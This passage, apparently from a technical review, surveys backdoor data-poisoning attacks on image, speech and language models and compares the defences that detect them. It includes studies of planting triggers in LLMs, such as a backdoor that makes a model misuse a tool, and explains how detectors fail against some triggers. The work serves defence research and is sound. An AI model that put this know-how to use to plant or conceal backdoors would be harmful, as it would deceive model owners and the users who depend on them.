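A real network has no weight set aside for a sticker, so it has to learn to detect one using the weights it has. Gu and colleagues looked for such detectors in their poisoned networks. The first layer of the digit network has 16 filters, small grids of weights that respond to particular local patterns. Some of these filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, whether it was a single bright pixel or a small pattern.

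The road-sign network had no such filters in its first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network may have learned to detect them over several layers. They compared average activity in a later layer on clean and triggered images, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

They also tested whether these neurons mattered. They multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor, then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs:

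| Factor | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

A network with no backdoor in its history scored 70.2% on the triggered signs. The 25% drop reported for the retrained network therefore comes from the version strengthened by a factor of 20, while the unchanged version scored only about 9 points below that network.

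Strengthening the neurons strengthened the backdoor, which is better evidence than activity alone. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, by about half as much. If the neurons responded only to the trigger, clean accuracy should have stayed the same. They may also respond weakly to some ordinary signs, which an average over many images could hide.

### Dirty and clean labels compared on speech

Li Xinyuan and colleagues compared dirty-label and clean-label poisoning on spoken commands. The attacker wanted the model to classify "activate" as "deactivate" whenever a recording contained a short car horn. In the dirty-label attack, they added the horn to "activate" recordings and relabeled them "deactivate". In the clean-label attack, they slightly altered "deactivate" recordings to resemble "activate", then added the horn and kept the labels.

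| Share of eligible recordings poisoned | Clean-label success | Dirty-label success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 81.7% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 21.0% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 98.7% |

The eligible recordings are those of the source class in the dirty-label attack and those of the target class in the clean-label attack, so the same percentage of them can mean a different number of recordings in each attack.

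Neither column rises steadily; dirty-label success, for example, falls by almost five points between 2% and 5%. Li Xinyuan and colleagues attribute the jumps in clean-label success to randomness in training, such as the parameters' starting values. To check, they repeated an improved clean-label attack ten times at 1.5%. It had succeeded 99.3% of the time in its first run, but the average over the ten runs was 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. At 10%, the average was 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

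No repeated runs of the dirty-label attack were reported, so its dip at 5% may be chance. The gaps between the two attacks at 1%, 2% and 5% are 74 to 99 points, too large and consistent to dismiss as noise. From 10% upwards, the attacks differ by about three points or less, and a single run of each can't show which is better.

The improved attack also supports the account of why models learn triggers. It poisons the target-class recordings that are hardest for an unpoisoned model to classify. At a poisoning rate of 10%, poisoning the hardest recordings gave a success rate of 99.8%, while poisoning the easiest gave 15.5%. At 5%, the hardest gave 79.5%, but the easiest gave 35.1%, higher than the 21.0% for a random selection, which may again be chance.

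Dirty-label attacks were also more effective than clean-label attacks on images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% of the examples poisoned. Accuracy on triggered test images fell from about 87% to 20% in one dirty-label attack and 50% in another, but only to 76% in a clean-label attack.

### Five, 57 and 115 faces

The face-recognition study by Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images, an average of about 468 per person, and the attacker puts every poisoned image under one name. The last three columns below follow from those figures:

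| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success | Share of all images | Share of the target person's images | Expected number among 90 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph | 5 | 100% | 0.0008% | 1.1% | 1 |
| Sunglasses | 57 | about 90% | 0.0095% | 10.9% | 10 |
| Blended random pattern | 115 | 97% | 0.019% | 19.7% | 18 |

Some people had many more images than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 images at random for each of the 1,283 people in every epoch, or pass through the data. For an average target person, about ten of those 90 draws would be sunglasses images. Adding thousands of other people to the dataset would shrink its poisoned share but wouldn't change that number.

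The poisoned images make up 10.9% of the person's folder even before resampling, but resampling makes the number the network trains on per epoch depend on the folder's size. If the person had 100 genuine images, the network would train on about 33 poisoned ones per epoch, compared with two or three if the person had 2,000. Without resampling, it would train on each of the 57 once per epoch in either case. Training lasted 450 epochs, so for an average person the network trained on a mislabelled face in sunglasses about 4,400 times.

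The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the network's earlier training. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network already trained on 2.6 million face images, and retrained only its last layer. The blended random pattern needed 11 poisoned images to reach a 99.9% success rate, while the Hello Kitty picture needed 1,154 to reach 92.7%. The random pattern was stronger in both training and use, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the fixed layers responded more distinctly to the random pattern than to the picture, and retraining the last layer could not change that.

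### Spare capacity

A model needs enough capacity to learn a second rule alongside the intended one if it is to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a formal version of this for problems with two classes in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier and $H$ the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Their *memorization capacity* is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate groups of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

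$$h(x) = b_i \text{ for every } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr[h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1,$$

where the probability is over ordinary data. In other words, the model can give any answer at all on those groups without making a single additional mistake on normal inputs. For a backdoor, the groups have to be inputs that carry a possible trigger.

Suppose one pixel is black in every genuine image, like the corner pixels in the digit dataset. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on the black pixel has no effect on clean images, so training can give it any value. If an attacker lights up that pixel in mislabelled examples, training can fit the wrong labels by making the weight large. More generally, if the data vary in only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions available to a linear classifier, the classifier's memorization capacity is at least $d - s$.

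Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity is at least one and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once. The capacity depends on the data as well as the model. For example, some linear classifiers have zero capacity when the data fill the space of possible inputs, because any change to the classifier then changes its prediction on some ordinary input.

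They also give a number of poisoned examples that is enough, up to a constant factor:

$$m \approx \frac{\mathrm{VC}(H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and $\delta$ is the chance that the attack as a whole fails. $\mathrm{VC}(H)$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so an attacker who has enough poisoned examples still has enough if the victim collects a thousand times as much clean data.

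However, the formula predicts actual counts poorly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a linear classifier has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 3,073. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a constant of one, the attacker would need more than 30,000 poisoned examples, but Turner and colleagues needed about 75 against a far more flexible network. The theorem also assumes that some available classifier is perfectly correct and that training finds one that fits every example. It explains why poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training set, but not why a few dozen are often enough.

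### Does the number matter, or the share?

Recent experiments on language models support the prediction that the number of poisoned examples matters. These experiments don't have source and target classes in the sense used here, but they vary the amount of clean data far more than most image studies do. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) added poisoned documents to the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger severely disrupted the output of every model, but with 100 it did not. The larger models trained on much more clean text, so the poisoned share fell more than 20-fold, from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, without weakening the attack.

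*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The backdoor made the model misuse a software tool, and a run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but success became common from about 1,000.

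The two thresholds differ, and both are well above the 57 sunglasses images. A fixed number therefore seems to hold only for a given task, trigger and training method, so a defender can't treat 250 or 1,000 as a safe limit.

The share of poisoned examples still affects whether the backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples taught the model when not to respond, and the backdoor was no longer hidden once the poisoned examples outnumbered them. Turner and colleagues saw a related effect when they put the trigger on all 5,000 images of the target class. The network came to depend on the trigger so completely that it misclassified images of that class whenever the trigger was missing.

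### Can one example be enough?

In principle, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Earlier proofs required either many poisoned examples or complete knowledge of the data.

For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every genuine example, so the clean data have little influence on what the classifier learns along it. The attacker places one example far out in that direction, with the target label. Its length $r$ must satisfy

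$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the greatest length of a genuine example, and $\tau$ limits how closely any of them lines up with the chosen direction. $C$ is a training setting that controls how much the classifier adjusts to fit individual examples. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds an amplified copy of the poisoned example to an input.

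With 10,000 genuine examples and $\tau = 0.02$, the formula requires a single poisoned example to be about 200 times as long as the longest genuine one. Pixel values have fixed limits, so no valid image could be that large. The required length is much smaller if the attacker knows a direction in which the genuine data are always zero, like the pixel that is always black. Then $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, however much clean data there is.

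Peinemann and colleagues report complete success on several real datasets with lengths far below the worst-case bound. They extend the proof to neural networks under further assumptions, but deliberately leave open whether a simple outlier check would catch the poisoned example. That example is an artificial point with no true class, so the attack isn't quite dirty-label poisoning.

An experiment in *Checkerboard* suggests that a real network can learn a trigger from one ordinary-looking example. A single correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image with the alternating pattern gave a success rate of 74.4%, which rose to 95.9% when the pattern was made stronger at the time of use. On larger photographs in 100 classes, however, the same kind of trigger needed 520 images, 40% of the target class, to reach 83.8%.

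### A trigger is a feature like any other

Khaddaj and colleagues measured how much each additional poisoned example contributes. For a feature such as a red square, let $g(k)$ be the model's average score for the given label on examples that have the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples with it. The *strength* of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

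One experiment added a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The number of poisoned images varied between halves. The score on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in training, while the score on clean images didn't change.

Adding more poisoned images eventually stops making the attack more effective. In a dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the images, a random half of the training data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference. When the networks trained on only 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images, the number of poisoned images did affect the attack's success.

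This way of measuring a trigger also applies to natural features. A model quickly learns to recognise a rare dog breed from a few photographs, just as it learns the sticker from a few stickered images. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a feature already in the data. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. Such a dataset could have arisen without an attack, if people happened to photograph their cats in hats.

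Some natural features work like triggers even when the model hasn't been poisoned. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to classify an image as "deer".

The argument implies that every method of finding poisoned examples depends on an assumption, not that finding them is impossible. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Against dirty-label poisoning, a defender can also look for images that contradict their labels. This check would not flag a cat in a hat that is labeled as a cat.

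## Can poisoned examples be found before or after training?

A dirty-label attack can leave several traces. The poisoned image doesn't match its label, the trained model represents it differently from genuine images with that label, and the model may learn it unusually quickly. After training, a small change to an input may be enough to make the model predict the target class. Most defences look for one of these traces, so they can fail against attacks that don't leave it. Some defences need the training data, while others need only the trained model.

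### Does the label match the image?

People can find dirty-label examples by inspecting enough of the data, but they are much worse at finding poisoned examples whose labels are correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the altered images that kept their true labels. Because that figure covers only correctly labeled images, it is weak evidence of how often people miss dirty-label examples.

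Software can make the same comparison for every image. In their October 2026 audit, Dey and Islam turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, so that similar images have similar features. One of their tests finds the 20 most similar images and counts how many have a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{\text{neighbours of image } i \text{ with a different label}}{20}.$$

Another test averages the features of all the images under each label, then checks whether an image is closer to another label's average than to its own label's.

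The source of the features matters more than the choice of test. In the attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the neighbour test scored a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 54.6% of the time when the features came from the poisoned model, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without these labels. Features from a network trained on the correct labels gave 99.5%, so the poisoned model's features worked badly because it had learned to fit the false labels. Thebaud and colleagues also use features learned without labels in their defence for speech.

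A good detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam compared their test based on class averages with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, and deleted the same number of images with each. On dogs relabelled as cats, Confident Learning scored slightly higher, 95.9% against 95.1%, but the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after retraining, compared with 25.7% for their own test. The score depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but they deleted only the few thousand ranked highest.

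The audit depends on the feature model being able to tell the source class from the target class. DINOv2 does this well on CIFAR-10, where it classifies 96.3% of images correctly from their neighbours alone. It might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam didn't test. They also studied attacks that change only labels. A small sticker probably wouldn't stop DINOv2 from recognising a dog, but a trigger that hides most of the dog might. Attackers who know the test can also choose their false labels with it in mind. Against such attackers, the test based on class averages found only 1.4% of the false labels, and the neighbour test found 58.5%.

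### Does it resemble a known poisoned example?

An investigator who has already confirmed a few poisoned examples can search for others like them. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, starts with a small set $G$ of examples that an expert has checked, each with a value $g_j$ of 1 if poisoned and 0 if clean. For every other image $i$, it computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

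where $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of the two images' features and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. The result is a weighted share of poisoned examples among the checked ones, and SAGE deletes the image if that share is at least one half. The features come from a network trained on a separate set of photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the checked set had only 22 images: two clean images from each class, plus two poisoned images. Han and colleagues tested SAGE against four backdoor attacks that poisoned 1% of the training set. SAGE reduced the success rate of an attack that used a patch as the trigger from 89.7% to 27.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy. It was less effective against an attack that blended the trigger over the image, reducing success from 93.8% to 46.2%.

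All of these were clean-label attacks, so it isn't known how well SAGE would work on dirty-label ones. Its formula doesn't use the class label, so SAGE wouldn't benefit from the mismatch between example and label that a dirty-label attack creates. SAGE also assumes that someone has already found the first poisoned examples and that the rest resemble them.

### Does one label contain two groups?

A model may classify a genuine cat and a stickered dog as "cat" for different reasons, and its internal activity may reflect this. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use that difference to find the poison:

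1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activity of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. For each class, compress these records to ten numbers per example and split them into two groups with k-means, which puts each example with the nearer of two group averages.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even in clean data. The simplest test compares the groups' sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually 15% to 85%, while clean classes tended to divide more evenly. But one clean class split 30% to 70%, almost the same as a road-sign class in which 30% of the examples were poisoned. A second test measures how distinct the two groups are, but it also gave similar values for some clean and poisoned classes.

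The most reliable test is to leave out one group of examples, train a new network on the rest, and use it to classify the group left out. The new network should give most genuine examples the label they already have, but it should classify stickered dogs labelled "cat" as dogs. The test requires another training run, but it separated every clean group from every poisoned one in the experiments.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned. It correctly sorted 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also worked when the poison came from three source classes. In the road-sign tests, however, they poisoned at least 15% of the attacked class, because smaller amounts didn't produce a working backdoor.

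### The spectral score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the network's internal representations, but give each example a score instead of forming groups. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that a late layer produces for example $x_i$, and let $\bar R$ be the average over the $n$ examples with the same label. The method finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies from the average along that direction:

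$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The vector $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $R(x_i) - \bar R$. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples under each label and retrains.

The direction of greatest variation can reveal the poison because two separate groups add variance along the line between them. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples under one label is poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. The covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction, is then

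$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term is nonzero only if the averages differ. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$ and the poisoned examples get high scores. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned cars to the images labelled "cat", the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

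They prove that the score separates the two groups reliably if

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 500 poisoned examples among 5,000 clean ones, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.09 and the averages must be at least 8 standard deviations apart. With 50 poisoned examples the distance rises to about 25. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the groups are closer. It does show why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

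Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one class. In most attacks it removed every poisoned image. The hardest case in their main results was a single altered pixel on aeroplanes labelled "bird". With 250 of these images, the attack worked 74.2% of the time before the deletion, and 57 poisoned images remained afterwards. Retraining still reduced attack success to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images.

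The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method deletes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it deletes 7,500 images from CIFAR-10, at least 7,000 of them clean. Dey and Islam counted the clean images lost when defending against an attack that relabelled trucks as deer. To catch 90% of the false labels, activation clustering had to delete 8,630 clean images, spectral signatures 11,145, and the test based on class averages and DINOv2 69. The first two deleted so many mostly because the defender doesn't know which class to search.

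Activation clustering depends on a model that has learned the trigger, so it did worse with DINOv2's features than with the poisoned model's. On dogs relabelled as cats, it ranked false labels above correct ones within the target class 90.3% of the time with the poisoned model's features, but only 12.2% of the time with DINOv2's. Comparing images with their labels works better with a model that hasn't learned the trigger.

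Both methods from 2018 rely on the model representing poisoned and genuine examples differently. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that these representations don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. The separation can also disappear when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, as in the clean-label attack described in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which used 100 poisoned images among 800. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

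### Does the model learn some examples too quickly?

Defenders can also look for poisoned examples during training. A sticker is such a simple feature that the model's loss on stickered dogs may soon fall below its loss on ordinary photographs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this difference in speed to train a clean model on poisoned data. Early in training, it sets aside the examples that the model has learned fastest. Later it trains the model to increase its loss on them, which is meant to break the link between trigger and label. The defender needs no trusted examples and doesn't have to know whether an attack took place.

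The evidence is mixed on whether models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cites an earlier study which found that networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, but notes that the study covered only simple patch attacks. In the all-to-X experiments by Wang, Tian and colleagues, the model learned poisoned examples with ten target classes more slowly than clean data.

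A common test for ordinary label errors deletes examples whose loss is still high at the end of training. It works poorly against backdoors because the trigger makes mislabelled examples easy to learn. It also did badly against Dey and Islam's label-only attacks, which put no trigger in the training images. To catch 90% of the false labels, it had to delete 14,382 clean images when trucks were labelled as deer and 29,393 when dogs were labelled as cats.

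### Is one class too easy to reach?

Someone who buys a trained model may never see its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for a backdoor in the model itself. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes clean images from all other classes look like $t$ to the model. Let $p$ be the patch's pattern and $m$ a mask that gives its strength at each pixel, from 0 to 1, as in masked blending. The search solves

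$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first part rewards patches that produce the answer $t$, and the second penalises large ones. For an ordinary class, the patch has to cover enough of the image to outweigh its real content. For the target class of a backdoor, something close to the trigger should be enough.

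The method then checks whether the smallest mask is an outlier. If $L$ is the list of mask sizes, one per class, the *anomaly index* is

$$\frac{|\min(L) - \text{median}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}(|L - \text{median}(L)|)}.$$

An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the class with the mask of 15 has an index of $54 / (1.4826 \times 6.5) \approx 5.6$ and is the suspected target.

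Neural Cleanse's outlier test can't work with only two classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, point out that two numbers are always equally far from their median, so the index is $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$ whatever the masks look like. They also tested Neural Cleanse on four large networks for each of two datasets, using a small patch trigger of the kind it should find. Every backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the poisoned model correctly in only one of the eight combinations, flagged both in two, and cleared both in five.

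### Newer tests of a finished model

Some classes are naturally easy to reach because they have strong features of their own, and these can hide a backdoor or cause a false alarm. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed *class subspace orthogonalization* (CSO) to deal with this. It modifies existing detectors, such as MMBD, which searches for an input $z$ that gives class $t$ the largest possible lead over every other class. If $g_k(z)$ is the model's score for class $k$, the modified search maximises

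$$g_t(z) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(z) - \lambda\, C_t(z),$$

where $C_t(z)$ measures how much the model's features for $z$ resemble the natural features of class $t$. The defender estimates those natural features from about ten clean images per class. Penalising them leaves an ordinary class with little to raise its score, while the target class still has the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested ten poisoned CIFAR-10 models for each attack, running every detector five times on each model. They used about the least poison that gave a high success rate, and counted a detection only if it named the right target:

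| Attack | Neural Cleanse | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, every other class as source | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| Patch, one source class | 94% | 66% | 96% |
| Patch, one source class and cover examples | 48% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint chessboard, every other class as source | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 70% | 32% | 78% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class and cover examples | 42% | 0% | 66% |
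| Warp, every other class as source | 26% | 90% | 88% |
| Warp, one source class | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No backdoor, correctly cleared | 72% | 86% | 96% |

CSO improved MMBD's results in almost every row and reduced false alarms from 14% to 4%. The results also depend on the poisoning rate. UNICORN, another detector, found 95% of patch backdoors in its original tests at a 5% poisoning rate, but 54% in this comparison at 0.1%.

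*LoRA as Oracle* (January 2026) looks for a backdoor's target class by testing each class in turn. Arazzi and Nocera keep the model's weights $W$ fixed and train a small addition to them, $\Delta W$, on clean images of the class. They expect the target class to need only a small $\Delta W$ that points in nearly the same direction as $W$, because the model already has a shortcut to that class. Each class's score is the alignment of $\Delta W$ with $W$ minus the relative size of $\Delta W$, after putting both on a common scale, and the class with the highest score is the suspected target. A second round uses artificial images generated from the model. If the two rounds disagree, the method returns several suspects instead of one.

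At a 20% poisoning rate, the method ranked the true target first in 86.7% of models, against 80.0% for MMBD and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. That rate is so high that, as Arazzi and Nocera point out, the target class holds about 28% of the training data, and anyone with access to the data could find it by counting labels. At a 1% rate on CIFAR-10, the method named about three suspects on average and included the true target 42% of the time, not much better than the 31% expected from picking that many classes at random. It also raised false alarms on a quarter of clean models, and on 42% of clean models with ten classes.

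Neural Cleanse did far worse in this study than in Yang and colleagues' study, even though this one used much more poison. Part of the gap arose because a third of the triggers were warps. The failures that Qiu and colleagues found suggest that the network and settings also matter, so a detection rate from one study may not hold for another model.

### What changes with the source, target and trigger?

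Neural Cleanse looks for one small change that moves every other class to the target. If the backdoor has a single source class, such as dogs, the real trigger isn't meant to move horses or ships, so the search needs a larger mask to move them too. The search may still succeed if the attack causes a lot of collateral damage, but cover examples make failure much more likely. In the table, they cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate for patches from 94% to 48%.

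A defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately. With ten classes, this takes 90 searches instead of ten. PT-RED, which searches this way, detected the single-source chessboard in every trial without cover examples and in 90% of trials with them. It detected the patch in only about 10% of trials, probably because it is designed for faint patterns added over the whole image. Comparing labels with images doesn't depend on which source classes the trigger affects, since a dog labelled "cat" is wrong whether or not the trigger would also work on a horse.

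The outlier test assumes that few classes are targets. If half of them are, the median mask shrinks too, and no target stands out. The search for a single patch also assumes that the trigger sends every class to the same target, which is no longer true when there are several. Activation clustering is less vulnerable because it examines each class separately. The digit attack on which it scored 99.97% was all-to-all, meaning that every class was a target.

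**A large or faint trigger.** Neural Cleanse penalizes large masks because it assumes that the trigger covers a small area. A pattern over the whole image violates this assumption, and a warp can't be written as a mask and a pattern. In the table, Neural Cleanse found the warp in 26% of trials when every other class was a source, and in none when only one class was. A faint trigger may defeat methods that examine representations by leaving poisoned and genuine examples too close together to separate.

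Tran and colleagues found that poisoned images mostly escaped deletion when the attack was fairly weak. In their main results, no poisoned images remained wherever the attack had worked at least 97% of the time. These experiments used simple triggers of one or a few pixels, and Abbasi and colleagues judge that such filters are better suited to dirty-label patches than to triggers that differ from image to image.

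### What does each method need?

| Method | Training data | Trusted examples | Additional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label audit with DINOv2 | Yes | None | One pass through a public model |
| SAGE | Yes | 22 in the main tests, two of them poisoned | A feature network trained once on other images |
| Activation clustering | Yes | None | A training run before cleaning, and sometimes one per suspect group |
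| Spectral signatures | Yes | None, but a limit on the amount of poison | A training run before cleaning |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Yes | None | A modified training run |
| Neural Cleanse | No | Clean images | One search per class |
| MMBD with CSO | No | About ten clean images per class | One search per class |
| LoRA as Oracle | No | A small clean set | One small addition to train per class |

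The first four methods delete examples, so the owner must then train the final model on what remains. Dey and Islam report that their audit and this training together take the equivalent of 1.08 ordinary training runs, compared with 2.00 for a method that must first train on the poisoned data. DINOv2 took less than five minutes to process 50,000 small images.

No single method performs best in every case. On the clean-label attacks studied by Han and colleagues, activation clustering reduced the success of one attack from 91.2% to 4.3% but had almost no effect on three others. FLARE, which combines activity from all layers, kept the success of every attack at or below about 10%, but the resulting models classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly. A comparison based only on attack success would rank FLARE near the top despite this low accuracy.

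### What can a dataset owner check?

An owner with the training data can start by counting the examples under each label and looking at a sample from every class. The owner can then use a model that was not trained on those labels to check each image against its label. If the owner has already trained a model on the data, splitting each class into two groups takes little extra work.

An owner can learn more by looking at the groups as well as their scores. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues displayed small copies of all the images in one suspect group labelled as speed-limit signs, the images were plainly stop signs with Post-it notes. In a set of film reviews, the most common words in the smaller group of supposedly negative reviews, which had 479 members, included "good", "fun" and the made-up signature that served as the trigger. An owner who finds such a pattern can add it to clean examples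 from every class and see whether the model's answers change. After deleting the suspect examples and retraining, the owner should repeat that test on the new model, because deleting most of the poison doesn't always remove the backdoor.

A negative result is weaker evidence. Suppose 5% of the models from some supplier have a backdoor, and a buyer tests one with MMBD and CSO. If the backdoors are patches with one source class and cover examples, the detector finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 4% of clean models. A model that passes then has about a 1.6% chance of being backdoored. If the backdoors are warps with one source class, the detector finds only 20%, and passing lowers the chance from 5% to about 4.2%. The buyer doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, so it's uncertain how much a pass lowers the risk.

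A clean audit of the original dataset also can't rule out poison that an outsourced trainer added later, or a backdoor in a pretrained model that the owner started from.

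## What happens when source, target and trigger are varied in one system?

Most comparisons of source classes, target classes and triggers come from separate studies that used different networks, data and amounts of poison. Thebaud and colleagues varied the source, target and trigger in one speech-command system. They ran every variation with and without a defence, which makes it possible to separate changes that help the model learn the trigger from those that help the poison escape detection.

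Their paper was posted as a preprint in June 2026, but the work dates from 2023. It appeared in the proceedings of a speech-recognition workshop in Taipei that December and cites nothing after that year, so its comparisons leave out the last three years of defences.

### The benchmark

The basic attack comes from GARD, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the agency complains that defences tend to work only against particular attacks, and asks for ones that work against broad categories. Researchers in the programme built a testbed called Armory so that teams could test their defences on the same attacks. Armory's *Scenarios* lists a dirty-label attack on speech commands among the standard tests, along with several defences. Two of these are controls, one that deletes training examples at random and one that deletes exactly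 the poisoned examples, which no real defender could do.

The data come from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. TensorFlow's version has 85,511 training recordings and 4,890 test recordings in 12 classes: ten commands such as "left" and "on", background noise, and a catch-all class of unknown words. The unknown words far outnumber every other class in training but make up about a twelfth of the test set, or 408 recordings, so each recording changes the attack success rate by about 0.25 percentage points.

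The victim model is a ResNet50, a 50-layer network of a type first developed for images. The baseline attack, described in the earlier sections, adds a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings, a tenth of the unknown words, and relabels them "left".

### Filtering by sound alone

Like the image audit by Dey and Islam, the defence compares each label with features learned without labels. A poisoned recording of "house" should still have features similar to those of other recordings of "house", whose labels differ from its own. Dey and Islam could use a public pretrained model, but Thebaud and colleagues learned the features from the training recordings.

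They used a method called DINO, short for "distillation with no labels", which Cho, Villalba and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Contrastive Self-supervised Learning for Utterance-Level Information Extraction from Speech*, had adapted from images to speech. It works as follows:

1. Cut several segments from random places in a recording. Cho and colleagues used two long ones and four short ones.
2. Add a different disturbance to each segment, such as background chatter, music or the echo of a room.
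3. Give all the segments to one network, the student, and only the long ones to a second network of the same design, the teacher.
4. Adjust the student so that its output for one segment matches the teacher's output for another segment of the same recording.

If the teacher's output is a list of probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and the student's is $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the loss for that pair of segments is

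$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln p_k.$$

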